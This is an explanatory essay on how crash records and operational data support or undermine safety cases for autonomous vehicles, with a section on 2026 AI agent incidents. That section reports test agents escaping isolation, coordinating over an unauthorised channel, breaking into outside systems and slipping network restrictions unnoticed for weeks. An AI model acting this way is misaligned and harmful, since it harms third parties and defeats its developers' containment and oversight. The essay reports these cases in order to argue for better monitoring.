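A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit a parked Chevrolet in Florida in 2019 and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing nearby. The driver admitted he had been distracted. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable, and Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts Tesla's share at $42.5 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages.

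Much of the dispute was about a file Tesla calls a collision snapshot. Electrek (2025), whose coverage of the case is strongly critical of Tesla, reports from the trial transcripts that the car uploaded the snapshot to the company's servers within about three minutes of the crash. The snapshot contained video, messages between the car's components and data from the event data recorder. After the server confirmed receipt, the car deleted its own copy.

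Tesla said during the lawsuit that it did not have the snapshot. The plaintiffs turned to a hacker who had spent years taking apart Autopilot computers and copying their data. He was confident he could find the snapshot. According to The Spokesman-Review, it showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including the young woman. Tesla has denied deliberately hiding the data.

Deleting a file after a successful upload is an ordinary way to save space, but in this case it left the only easily accessible copy with a company that had a strong interest in the outcome. A hash chain would not have solved this problem, because it cannot compel a log's owner to release the log.

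Once the plaintiffs had the data, they could base their arguments on what the system had detected as well as what the driver had done. Their main claims about the design were that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers from the verdict that the jury agreed, and suggests that the allegations about deleted data may have influenced the punitive damages.

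A verdict is much less precise than an engineering report because it does not establish which design change would have prevented the crash. An award of damages also does not require the company to change the design. The case therefore provides good evidence that recorded data can be decisive in assigning responsibility, but little evidence about whether such data makes later cars safer.

### AI agents in 2026

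Everyone knew about the vehicle crashes immediately, but companies running AI agents sometimes took weeks to learn that anything had gone wrong.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber capabilities, and they were supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July.

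METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Enough of these exchanges survived for METR to reconstruct how the agents had cooperated.

The agents' purpose is less certain. METR thought they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, so an investigator would need to check this interpretation by rerunning the test under different scoring rules.

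OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got past network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run. The agent may have exploited a different weakness from the one in July, but the incident shows that OpenAI had not yet solved the general problem of containing agents.

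Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The Anadolu Agency reported that this happened during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April, and that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest test. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September and further unintended actions in October. It also halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

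In June, an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI learned of this only in August. Even a complete log of the agent's actions could not have helped OpenAI limit the consequences until somebody examined it.

The Hugging Face intrusion, the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and the death in Tempe all happened during testing, while Cruise's taxi and the Tesla were in ordinary service. A test on a public road, or on a computer that can reach the internet, can do harm, so developers need to monitor such tests as they would a system in service.

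### Records that nobody had examined

Uber had the clearest opportunity to learn from its records before an accident. Its cars had cameras pointed at the operators, and the company regularly reviewed recordings of the road to develop its software, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos of operators.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's checks identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. The company dismissed nine and retrained the others. It usually made these checks after a report of a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the Tempe crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Random checks might have caught her using her phone, but there is no way to know whether she had used it on earlier trips.

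Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from marked crossings. Operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained operators for this on a closed course, but the software's designers made no allowance for it. More detailed logging would have helped little here, because Uber lacked a procedure for turning what operators already knew into a software requirement.

A fault in the notification system partly caused the delay at Cruise. The system prioritized the collision video and processed it early, but notified employees only when all the car's other data had arrived, more than four hours later. This is easy to fix, and a company can test the fix by staging an incident and timing how long the right person takes to see the video. But the delay doesn't explain what Cruise told regulators, because the engineer had already warned his colleagues and the link to the full video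 had arrived before the meetings began.

The agents' activity was harder to detect because no crash prompted anyone to look. An operator can't read tens of thousands of messages by hand, so it needs automatic checks for events that should never happen, such as a connection from an isolated test to the outside world. METR's reconstruction shows that investigators can make sense of such a large record afterwards, but only recognising the pattern while the agents were still active would have protected Hugging Face.

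### Access to the evidence

The NTSB had the easiest access to records. Uber supplied its data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators checked this material against sources that Uber did not control, including the Volvo's modules, the streaming records and their own observations at the site.

Exponent depended much more on the company it was investigating. It inspected the car and spent several days examining the data frame by frame, but it used Cruise's software to display the data and relied on Cruise's engineers to explain the design. It warned that it could not guarantee the material was accurate or complete. Its account of the collision is still persuasive, because it identifies several faults in Cruise's product and the video, speed and steering data are consistent with one another. The redactions make it difficult for outside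 engineers to judge whether the collision software had other weaknesses.

Cruise's meetings with regulators also show that offering people access to evidence does not ensure that they understand it. Cruise sent the full video to the federal road safety regulator within hours. Its employees said they also showed it without technical problems to San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department, and discussed the dragging with them. The Department of Motor Vehicles, however, said it learned about the dragging from another agency. If Cruise's representatives had mentioned the dragging at their meeting with the department, the quality of the connection would have mattered much less.

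### Testing the fixes

The best-documented tests of a fix followed the Tempe crash. Uber simulated the circumstances of the crash with a September 2018 version of its software. That version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked early enough to avoid her.

Volvo separately simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed if Uber had left it on. It varied the woman's walking speed and angle to produce 20 versions of the encounter. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, then tested a standard Volvo of the same model on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either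 avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's trial are evidence that Uber removed a useful safeguard when it switched off the emergency braking. Only Uber's simulation tested the repaired driving software, and Uber ran it in-house, using the same crash that had guided the repair. Uber also reported that removing the one-second pause had not caused more false alarms, but at the time its cars were driving at no more than 40 kilometres an hour, compared with 72 before the crash.

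Like Uber's simulation, Cruise's statement that an updated car would have stayed still is limited because it concerns a single collision. To support a wider safety claim, Cruise would need to show that the software responds correctly to other people who are partly hidden at impact, and that errors elsewhere in the map do not make the car move again.

Developers can find some of these additional test cases in their own archives. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, with cameras recording continuously. If Uber had kept enough of those recordings, it could have tested the new software on footage of many other people crossing the road, including some who changed speed or direction in ways the engineers had not thought to simulate.

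## How much safety can past operation demonstrate?

Recordings can supply test cases, but a fleet's operating history may also be evidence of safety. If the 50 shuttles run for a year without a harmful collision, the town will want to cite that year in the safety case. Statistics can be used to quantify how much safety such a year demonstrates, which for rare accidents is usually less than people expect.

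### Operation without failure

Assume that harmful collisions happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per operating hour. The probability of having none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

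Statisticians call this 95 per cent upper limit the rule of three. The shuttles run for 182,500 hours a year, so a year without a harmful collision gives a limit of about 1.6 per 100,000 hours. The rate claimed in the safety case is less than one per 10 million hours, which is 164 times lower.

| Claimed limit on the rate | Hours needed without a failure | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1.6 |
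| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 16 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 164 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 16,400 |

A fleet of about 8,200 shuttles could cover 30 million hours in one year, provided they all ran the same software in the same conditions. One harmful collision in that time would raise the limit from 3/T to about 4.7/T, and the required operating time from 30 million hours to 47 million.

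The limit is an upper bound, though it is easy to misread as an estimate. The shuttles' true collision rate may be far below 1.6 per 100,000 hours, but one year without collisions cannot show this. The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were above the limit, a year without collisions would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below the limit.

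Records are more useful for claims lower in the safety case, which concern more frequent events. At two encounters an hour, 365,000 pedestrians a year step into a shuttle's path. If the log contains at most 75 misses, it supports the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 4,000, again with 95 per cent confidence. The laser scanner is harder to assess because it is needed only when the detector has missed someone. To show that it then fails at most 1 time in 1,000, the town would need 3,000 detector misses without a scanner failure, which would take 40 years at 75 misses a year. A track team would have to recreate the rain, but by staging 40 encounters an afternoon it could finish in 75 afternoons.

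### Classic results on very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explained how serious this problem is for life-critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, the level that aviation expects for catastrophic failures. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years for one computer, or 342 years for a thousand computers running side by side.

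They also examined a possible shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would very rarely fail together. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and testing for independence at such low failure rates is itself infeasible. The shuttle's safety case avoids part of this problem by stating the scanner's failure rate for cases where the detector has already failed, but someone still has to measure that rate.

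Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the question from the side of belief. For an observer who starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate, and has seen T hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

T ÷ (T + t)

After one clean year, such an observer should give the shuttles an even chance of a second clean year and only a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. Littlewood and Strigini also considered good engineering practice and models of how reliability improves as developers fix faults. Combining different kinds of evidence helped, but not enough to validate the most demanding targets.

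Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The cars would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that they are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, allowing for the deaths that would probably occur over that distance.

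### Conservative Bayesian inference

After the same year without failures, the rule of three gives the same upper limit on the failure rate for a thoroughly tested shuttle and an untested one. Bayesian inference can take the earlier evidence into account. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as the operating hours accumulate. When there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate.

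Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system meets the developer's engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

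For a record without failures, the least favourable prior contains just two rates. With probability θ the system only just meets its goal, ε. Otherwise its rate is just above the claimed limit, p, where a clean record is least able to expose it. Zhao and colleagues work in miles. In hours, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

θe^(−εT) ÷ [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

For the shuttles, *p* is one harmful collision in 10 million hours. Suppose the developer aimed for one in 100 million. The number of hours needed for 95 per cent confidence then depends on how confident the assessor was, before the service opened, that the developer had met this goal.

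| Confidence before opening | Collision-free hours needed | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million | 313 |
| 50% | 33 million | 179 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 45 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

If an assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence in the main claim, one year without a collision raises it to only 90.1 per cent, so nearly all of that confidence still comes from work done before deployment. The same year adds more support to a weaker claim. Combined with the same prior, it supports an upper limit of about 4 collisions per million hours, compared with 16 under the rule of three.

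Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results for cars. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as they are, while an assessor who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. The RAND figure of 275 million lies between the two.

The method depends on the starting confidence being justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of dangerous faults. Engineers may have that history for a simple safety system without learned parts, such as the shuttle's scanner, but it hardly exists yet for neural networks, so a figure of 90 per cent could easily be a guess. A clean record also can't support a rate better than the engineering goal, because the original statement included no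 confidence in a better one.

A single failure has a much larger effect than in the rule of three. The least favourable prior assumes that a failure would be almost impossible if the system were as good as its developer hoped, so one failure is strong evidence that it is not. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles when one death has occurred. An assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

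A prior is also conservative only for the quantity that the assessor chose. The prior above gives the lowest confidence that the shuttles meet their limit, but not the highest expected number of collisions. Suppose the 10 per cent doubt concerns a rate of one collision in 100,000 hours instead of a rate just above the limit. After a year without collisions, the expected rate is about ten times higher than under the two-rate prior, even though confidence that the shuttles meet the limit has risen to 98 per cent. A regulator who cares about expected injuries needs a separate calculation.

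Both methods assume that failures are independent, but failures may cluster. For example, one rainstorm can blur the cameras of all 50 shuttles at once. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to systems in which one failure changes the chance that the next run also fails.

### Waymo's record

The best field evidence for a system that relies on machine learning probably comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to June 2026. It compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The intervals are approximate and treat the human benchmark as exact.

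| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The underlying method has been peer reviewed, most recently in a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues covering 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the paper's main results as 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections. Waymo produced the research, but it publishes the crash identifiers and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

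An independent comparison gives a smaller reduction. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that is not yet peer reviewed, studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

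The rear-end crash figures support a real difference in driving. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. If the low overall rate were just a result of how people report crashes, both kinds should have fallen by similar amounts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all operators that report to the US road safety regulator, found the same pattern without using mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the other vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit.

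Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers in those cities would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it still hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in them, although its total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles.

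Small samples also limit conclusions about particular cities. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent above the human rate, but this was based on two crashes. The true rate could plausibly be from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

### Choosing what to compare

The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most and increases the police figures to allow for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area and don't adjust for unreported injuries. Weighting by street is reasonable if dense streets are more dangerous for everyone, but it makes the estimated advantage depend on a model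 of where crashes happen.

Under-reporting matters because Waymo has to report far more than human drivers do. Waymo cites federal estimates that people fail to report about 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of those with injuries. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents in Teoh and colleagues' study. Counting all of them as crashes would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but many were scrapes that no driver would have reported to the police. Removing the correction for unreported injuries from Waymo's own figures has a much smaller effect, reducing its advantage from 82 to about 74 per cent.

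Teoh and colleagues had to judge from operators' written descriptions whether each incident was serious enough to count, and Jang found that these descriptions often leave out relevant facts. In 46 per cent of the crashes where the official form named a police agency, the description never mentioned the police and a language model judged from it that the crash was not reportable. Teoh and colleagues checked their own coding and found police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes they had classed as too minor. If the same share of Waymo's driverless crashes classed as too minor should have counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 44 per cent below the human rate.

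Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because fewer people can be hurt. Nearly half the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole reduction, although they probably explain some of it.

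The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a system can do better than average and still make mistakes that a sober, attentive person would not. Teoh and colleagues therefore say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a service safe. Waymo uses its safety case to decide before deployment whether a release is safe enough, and later uses the crash data to check that process.

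Crash counts also combine crashes from every cause, including mechanical failure. When Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, the one most clearly the company's fault involved a wheel coming off. The cause makes little difference to passengers, but the crash is not evidence about the neural networks.

### When the past stops being a guide

All these calculations assume that future operation will resemble the past. Waymo combines miles driven with many software releases, because separating them by release would leave too few crashes to analyse. The combined miles give a fair picture of the service's record so far, but they can't all be used to support a claim about the current software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them.

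In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) tried to account for updates by modelling the trend in how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars over 51 months. They think such models could help plan tests. In a later paper, Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on the trend itself. A driver taking over is also a different event from a crash.

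Moving a system to a new place raises a similar difficulty. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and is about to start driving in another. They ask how many more miles it must drive there before an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car | Further miles needed without a death |
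|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One per cent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. The mileage required for the second city is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor had strong evidence that the car met its goal in the first city, but has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse in the second. More miles in the first city eventually stop helping, because an extremely long clean record there may mean that the city is unusually easy, which would make the record weak evidence about the second.

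Cautious early use can make a safety record look stronger than it is. Suppose the town withdraws the shuttles whenever heavy rain is forecast, so that only 2 per cent of the first year's hours are in heavy rain. If no harmful collisions occur in those 3,650 hours, the upper limit on the rate in heavy rain is about 8 per 10,000 hours, which is 50 times the limit for the year as a whole. If the town then starts running the service in all weathers, the whole-year limit no longer applies. Remote supervisors who watch every trip in the first months also make the record look stronger, because they prevent some collisions that would otherwise happen.

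Starting cautiously is still sensible. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage of a deployment to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over the next period. The developer begins with little exposure and expands as the record justifies it. For example, the town could start with five shuttles in dry weather and treat rain as a new stage with its own record.

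If only a fraction *r* of harmful collisions enter the log, a log that records none gives an upper limit of 3/(rT) instead of 3/T. With the 68 per cent reporting rate for human injury crashes, this is about 4.4/T. Finding *r* is difficult because the log does not contain the unreported collisions. The town could estimate it by comparing its records with hospital visits and insurance claims.

Crash data omit some failures even when everyone reports honestly. If a car swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a third vehicle, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison with human drivers because nothing touched its car. Police figures for human drivers omit such crashes too, so the comparison is fair, but both sets of figures undercount harm. A log can also record a failure in too little detail. Salako and Muhammad studied monitors that decide whether a car may continue or must be stopped from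 doing so. Such a monitor can brake needlessly or fail to brake for a real danger. They found that when a log counts errors without giving their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use it conservatively.

Classifying the errors also takes work. If a shuttle brakes and nobody is hurt, the log does not show whether braking was necessary, so an analyst again has to simulate what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad do not account for mistakes in these judgements, so the uncertainty is larger than their results suggest.

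### Joining tests and operation in one calculation

Some of these problems can be given numbers and included in the safety case. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, do this for a camera system that recognises stop signs on German roads. The target is that it misses at most 2 signs in 1,000 without giving a warning. Leaving aside errors in the test labels, the probability of such a miss is at most

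f × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g)

Here *f* is the upper limit on the failure rate in tests, *d* is the share of failures that a runtime monitor catches, *o* is the share of use that falls outside the operating domain, and *g* is the share of that use that the system detects. The formula assumes that the system always fails outside its domain, since nobody can test everything it might meet there.

Kläs and colleagues use operational data to estimate *o*. In the example, they estimate that 0.05 per cent of use will be outside the domain, based on records of where earlier vehicles drove, recorded images and the rate at which signs change. They then add one consideration at a time and calculate the highest test failure rate that would still meet the target.

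| Consideration added | Highest permitted failure rate in tests |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.0020 |
| Some use outside Germany or with changed signs | 0.0015 |
| A monitor that catches at least 30% of failures | 0.0021 |
| Satellite positioning that detects most use outside Germany | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of test images | 0.0015 |

Wrong labels have a large effect because Kläs and colleagues assume that each one hides a real failure. Accounting for labelling errors alone tightens the limit from fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images to fewer than 64. A safety case that ignored these errors could therefore accept a detector with more than twice as many misses as it should.

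The result depends on the quality of its inputs. Kläs and colleagues say that estimating *o* usually requires expert judgement as well as data, and that nobody can yet reliably measure how well the more advanced methods detect unfamiliar inputs. They had also not yet applied their method to a real product. The method's practical advantage is that the operator can replace an estimate with a measurement once the system is in service. If 0.1 per cent of use turned out to be outside the domain, rather than 0.05 per cent, the highest permitted failure rate would fall from 0.0015 to about 0.0011. A detector approved with a test limit of 0.0014 would then miss its target.

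## How can operational data show that a safety case no longer holds?

A year of operation can provide strong evidence against a safety claim even when it is too short to provide much support for it. The shuttles would need 164 collision-free years to support their claim of less than one harmful collision per 10 million hours. But if the claim is true, the fleet has at most a 1.8 per cent chance of a harmful collision in its first year, and about a 1 in 6,000 chance of two. One harmful collision that year would be good reason to doubt the claim, and two would nearly refute it.

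Operational data can also count against the claim about the laser scanner much sooner than they can support it. The claim is that the scanner fails in at most 1 in 1,000 detector misses, and supporting it takes 3,000 misses without a scanner failure. If the claim is true, the chance of a scanner failure within the first 50 misses is under 5 per cent, so a single failure that early would count heavily against the claim.

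### From claims to indicators

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use safety performance indicators to look for evidence that contradicts the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The percentage of objects a camera misses is not an indicator by itself, because whether a rate of, say, 1 per cent is acceptable depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives. Many companies also set a threshold for ride smoothness, but smoothness is an indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

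Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive the indicators from the safety case before deployment. For each claim and piece of evidence in the argument, they ask what could happen in service to defeat it. They then specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what triggers a response. In their example, a self-driving car's test results count as evidence only while the test vehicle resembles the cars on the road, so one of the things they monitor is vehicle change reports.

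Suppose the town opens a second route along the harbour, where ten shuttles run at walking pace. Because impacts at that speed are gentler, the route's safety case can tolerate a less accurate detector. The case assumes two encounters an hour, a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, a scanner that then fails 1 time in 1,000, and harm in 1 in 40 of the encounters where both fail. Multiplying these rates again gives one harmful collision per 20 million hours, half the rate the main claim allows. The safety case might use the following indicators.

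| Assumption | What to count | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| At most two encounters an hour | Encounters in the logs | More than 2,100 in 1,000 hours |
| The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | Misses that another sensor or a person confirms | 30 or more in 20,000 encounters |
| After a miss, the scanner fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | Failures to stop | Any in the first 50 misses |
| The shuttles carry the same cameras and computers as the tested ones | Workshop change reports | Any change that nobody has assessed |

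The table has no row for the 1 in 40 because measuring it would take more collisions than the town hopes ever to have. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a safety case is usually too large for every claim to have an indicator. They add that a claim can be false even when its indicator shows no breach, so an absence of breaches is weaker evidence for a claim than a breach is against it.

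The first three rows contain leading indicators, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Collisions are a lagging indicator. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It recommends comparing the two kinds so that developers improve any leading indicators that failed to predict an accident.

### Thirty misses in 20,000 encounters

After 100 days the harbour shuttles have run 10,000 hours and met 20,000 pedestrians. The log contains 30 confirmed misses, where a detector at the limit of its claim would produce 20 on average. If misses are independent, the number in a period follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of *k* or more when *m* are expected is

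P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−m) m^j ÷ j!, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

For *m* = 20 and *k* = 30, this probability is about 0.02. A detector that only just met its claim would do this badly in about one period out of 46.

It is easy to mistake the figure for the probability that the claim is true. Suppose good test evidence had made an assessor 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was 1 in 1,000, and the only alternative the assessor considered was 1.5 in 1,000. Thirty misses are 8.7 times as likely at the higher rate, so the assessor's confidence falls to 69 per cent. The claim is now in serious doubt, but the assessor could still reasonably think it more likely true than false. Koopman and Kane's rule that a breach makes a claim false is therefore best used to decide what to do next.

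The assumption that the misses are independent also needs checking. If eight of the 30 misses came from one parade of people in carnival costumes, they are closer to one independent event than to eight, and the 0.02 overstates the evidence.

At 1.5 misses per 1,000, the calculated rate for this kind of accident rises to one per 13.3 million hours. That is three-quarters of the total rate the main claim allows, and the safety case had allotted it only half. The main claim may still be true, but the argument in the safety case no longer supports it. Another 100 days at the higher rate would add only about 0.00025 expected collisions, so this figure alone would hardly justify withdrawing all ten shuttles.

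It does justify postponing any expansion, reviewing the 30 recordings, and suspending the service in whatever conditions the misses share. If 18 of the misses happened in rain, the shuttles can stay in the depot on wet days while the developer investigates. The engineers should check the scanner first, in case the same cause affects both sensors.

Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from reducing speeds to closing part of the operating domain to grounding the fleet. How quickly an operator must act depends on both the added risk and the fleet's size. Ten shuttles take 100 days to run 10,000 hours, while 10,000 shuttles would take one hour.

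### Who notices a miss?

The detector's own output can't show how many objects it missed. On the harbour route, some misses show up when the scanner brakes for an object that the detector never listed, and human reviewers find others by watching recordings.

If these checks find only half of all misses, a detector at its limit would produce about 10 confirmed misses in 20,000 encounters. A count of 20 would then appear to meet the limit exactly, although the true number was about 40. The town can estimate how many misses it is overlooking by comparing two independent checks. Suppose the scanner found 24 of the 30 known misses, the reviewers found 18, and 12 were on both lists. The scanner caught 12 of the reviewers' 18, so it probably catches about two-thirds of all misses. Its 24 would then put the total at about 36, including six that neither check found. The estimate is too low if the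 same conditions make misses hard for both checks to find, as thick fog might.

Engineers also need to count incidents across the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. When one happens, engineers have to look at the fleet's history to judge whether it was the one the case allowed for or part of a trend, because they can't tell from the data on board the vehicle involved.

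### Dynamic safety cases

Finding a breach is of little use if nobody updates the safety case. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Habli and Pai proposed connecting the safety argument to operational data so that engineers could keep it up to date. Habli's slides on the idea, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describe a four-step cycle: identify the sources of uncertainty in the case, monitor them, analyse the data and respond.

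Some responses can be automatic. In one of Habli's examples, part of an argument assumes that traffic density stays below a set level. If density reaches that level, software removes the parts of the argument that depend on the assumption, so that people stop relying on a conclusion that has lost its support. In another example, when confidence in a claim drops below a threshold, the software gives an engineer the urgent task of inspecting the evidence behind it.

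*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives a numerical example involving an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with a neural network. One safeguard disengages the network when its position estimates go wrong. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, an estimated reliability of 0.75. The operator then lets the network continue for longer before it is disengaged, to get aircraft off the runway sooner. By the original definition of failure, the safeguard now fails in 4 of 10 operations. Pooling these operations with the flight tests gives 30 successes in 42, which lowers the estimated reliability to 0.71, and the calculated probability of running off the side of the runway rises by 49 per cent.

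That increase leaves the risk in the same official category. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the calculated probability rises to about 15 times the original and exceeds the approved level, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening practical drift. They insist that the operator keep counting failures by the original definition, because a relaxed definition would hide the change.

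The figures are illustrative, and the example's alarm would work poorly in practice. It allows two failures in ten operations, but a safeguard that performed exactly as well as it did in testing would exceed that limit nearly half the time.

In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) choose a response by comparing the recalculated risk with the approved limit. If the risk has risen but remains below the limit, the operator may improve the weak safeguards or accept the risk. If it exceeds the limit, operation should stop. They also consider accidents becoming more frequent even though every cause and safeguard performs as predicted, in which case the design analysis must have left something out.

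Keeping a safety argument current takes a lot of work. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change forces many others, and criticizes standards for requiring revisions without explaining how to make them. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) still found few practical applications of dynamic safety cases.

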